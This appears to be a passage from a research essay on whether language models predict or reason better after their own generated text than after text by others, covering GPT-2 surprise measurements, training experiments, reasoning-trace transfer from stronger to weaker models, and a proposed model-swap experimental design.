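GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, so a model that gave them all equal probability would have a surprise of 10.8 nats at any token. GPT-2's surprise was 9.6 nats higher after its own most probable text than after the original text. It therefore did worse than blind guessing, unless its surprise after the original text was below 1.2 nats, which is very unlikely for human writing. The model had given high probability to a continuation that didn't match the human text. Random tokens probably raise surprise less because they leave the probability spread over more possible next tokens.

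The test is harsh on generated text. The text stops after 32 tokens, often mid-sentence, and the measurement covers only the first human token that follows, so the model might recover quickly. The generated text also replaces the human text that led up to that token. Quiet-STaR's hidden thoughts, by contrast, left all the human text in place, and training favoured thoughts that predicted it well. Yuan and colleagues' result shows that fluent text that is easy for the model to predict can make its next prediction much worse, but it doesn't rule out that a model's own text can sometimes help to predict someone else's.

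The comparison also lacks a condition that uses fluent human writing from a different page, which would show whether the harm comes from the model's own text or from any coherent passage that departs from the original page.

Yuan and colleagues found the same split when they trained new models on such text. In ordinary training, every token is both a target to predict and context for later predictions. They separated the two roles by giving the model one version of the text to read and another to predict. Generated text did less harm than random tokens as a target but more harm as context. For SmolLM2, a small open model, both differences were about 0.05 nats per token on clean text. When the replacements served in both roles, generated text did less harm overall than random tokens.

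A further experiment suggests that the problem is the mismatch with what follows, rather than predictability. It replaced single words and separately varied how well each replacement fitted the text before it and the text after it. A better fit to the earlier text made a replacement slightly better as context if it also suited the later text, but worse if it did not.

### Reasoning by a stronger model

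Text by others can greatly improve a model's accuracy on questions with known answers. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four weaker models the reasoning traces of three stronger ones. On AIME problems, the weaker models scored between 15.6% and 45.6% with their own reasoning, and the stronger ones scored between 70.0% and 84.4%. With a complete trace from a stronger model, the weaker models came within 0.17 percentage points of that model's accuracy on average. The gap was 0.46 points on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and 3.63 points on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

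A model can use a trace it didn't write, but much of the benefit on AIME came from copying the answer. When the weaker models had to answer immediately from the first part of a trace, 94.5% of their first correct answers came after the trace had stated the answer.

When the models could continue the reasoning themselves, however, 88.1% of the first correct answers on AIME came before the trace stated the answer. This figure probably overstates how much the trace helped, because each model tried again after every tenth of the trace and could sometimes solve the problem alone. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked separately at 494 cases in which the weaker model had failed without the trace and succeeded before the answer appeared. In about half of these, the trace had supplied a general approach, and in most of the others, intermediate results.

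Because the traces came from stronger models, the better scores show that the quality of the text can easily outweigh any advantage from familiar wording, not that text by others is better than a model's own.

### What a fair comparison needs

To test whether a model benefits from a text because it wrote it, an experimenter needs a target that doesn't depend on the model, such as an answer key or the next sentence of a human document. The control text must come from another author and be equally good. It should be about the same length, and both texts should stop before they state the answer.

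Equal quality is hard to arrange directly, but two models of similar ability can swap texts. Let $s_{AB}$ be the score of model A after reading text by model B, and so on. Then

$$\text{advantage of own text}=\tfrac12\big[(s_{AA}-s_{AB})+(s_{BB}-s_{BA})\big].$$

If B writes better solutions, and better text helps both models about equally, then A's advantage from using its own text falls and B's rises by about the same amount, so the effect of quality cancels out in the average. In an invented example, A scores 70% with its own text and 74% with B's, while B scores 78% with its own and 70% with A's. The differences are −4 and +8 points, so own text has an average advantage of 2 points even though A does better with B's text.

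Existing experiments cover parts of this design. In the May 2026 experiment, five models read one another's replies. Repeating that exchange with questions that have known answers would measure accuracy. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) cuts off a model's solution partway, has a second model from the same or a different family finish it, and scores the final answer. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) gives 15 models correct or misleading partial reasoning from other sources. Adding each model's own partial solutions, matched for quality, would allow a comparison between the model's own text and text by others. Recording entropy in the same runs would show whether models that become more confident after their own text also become more accurate.
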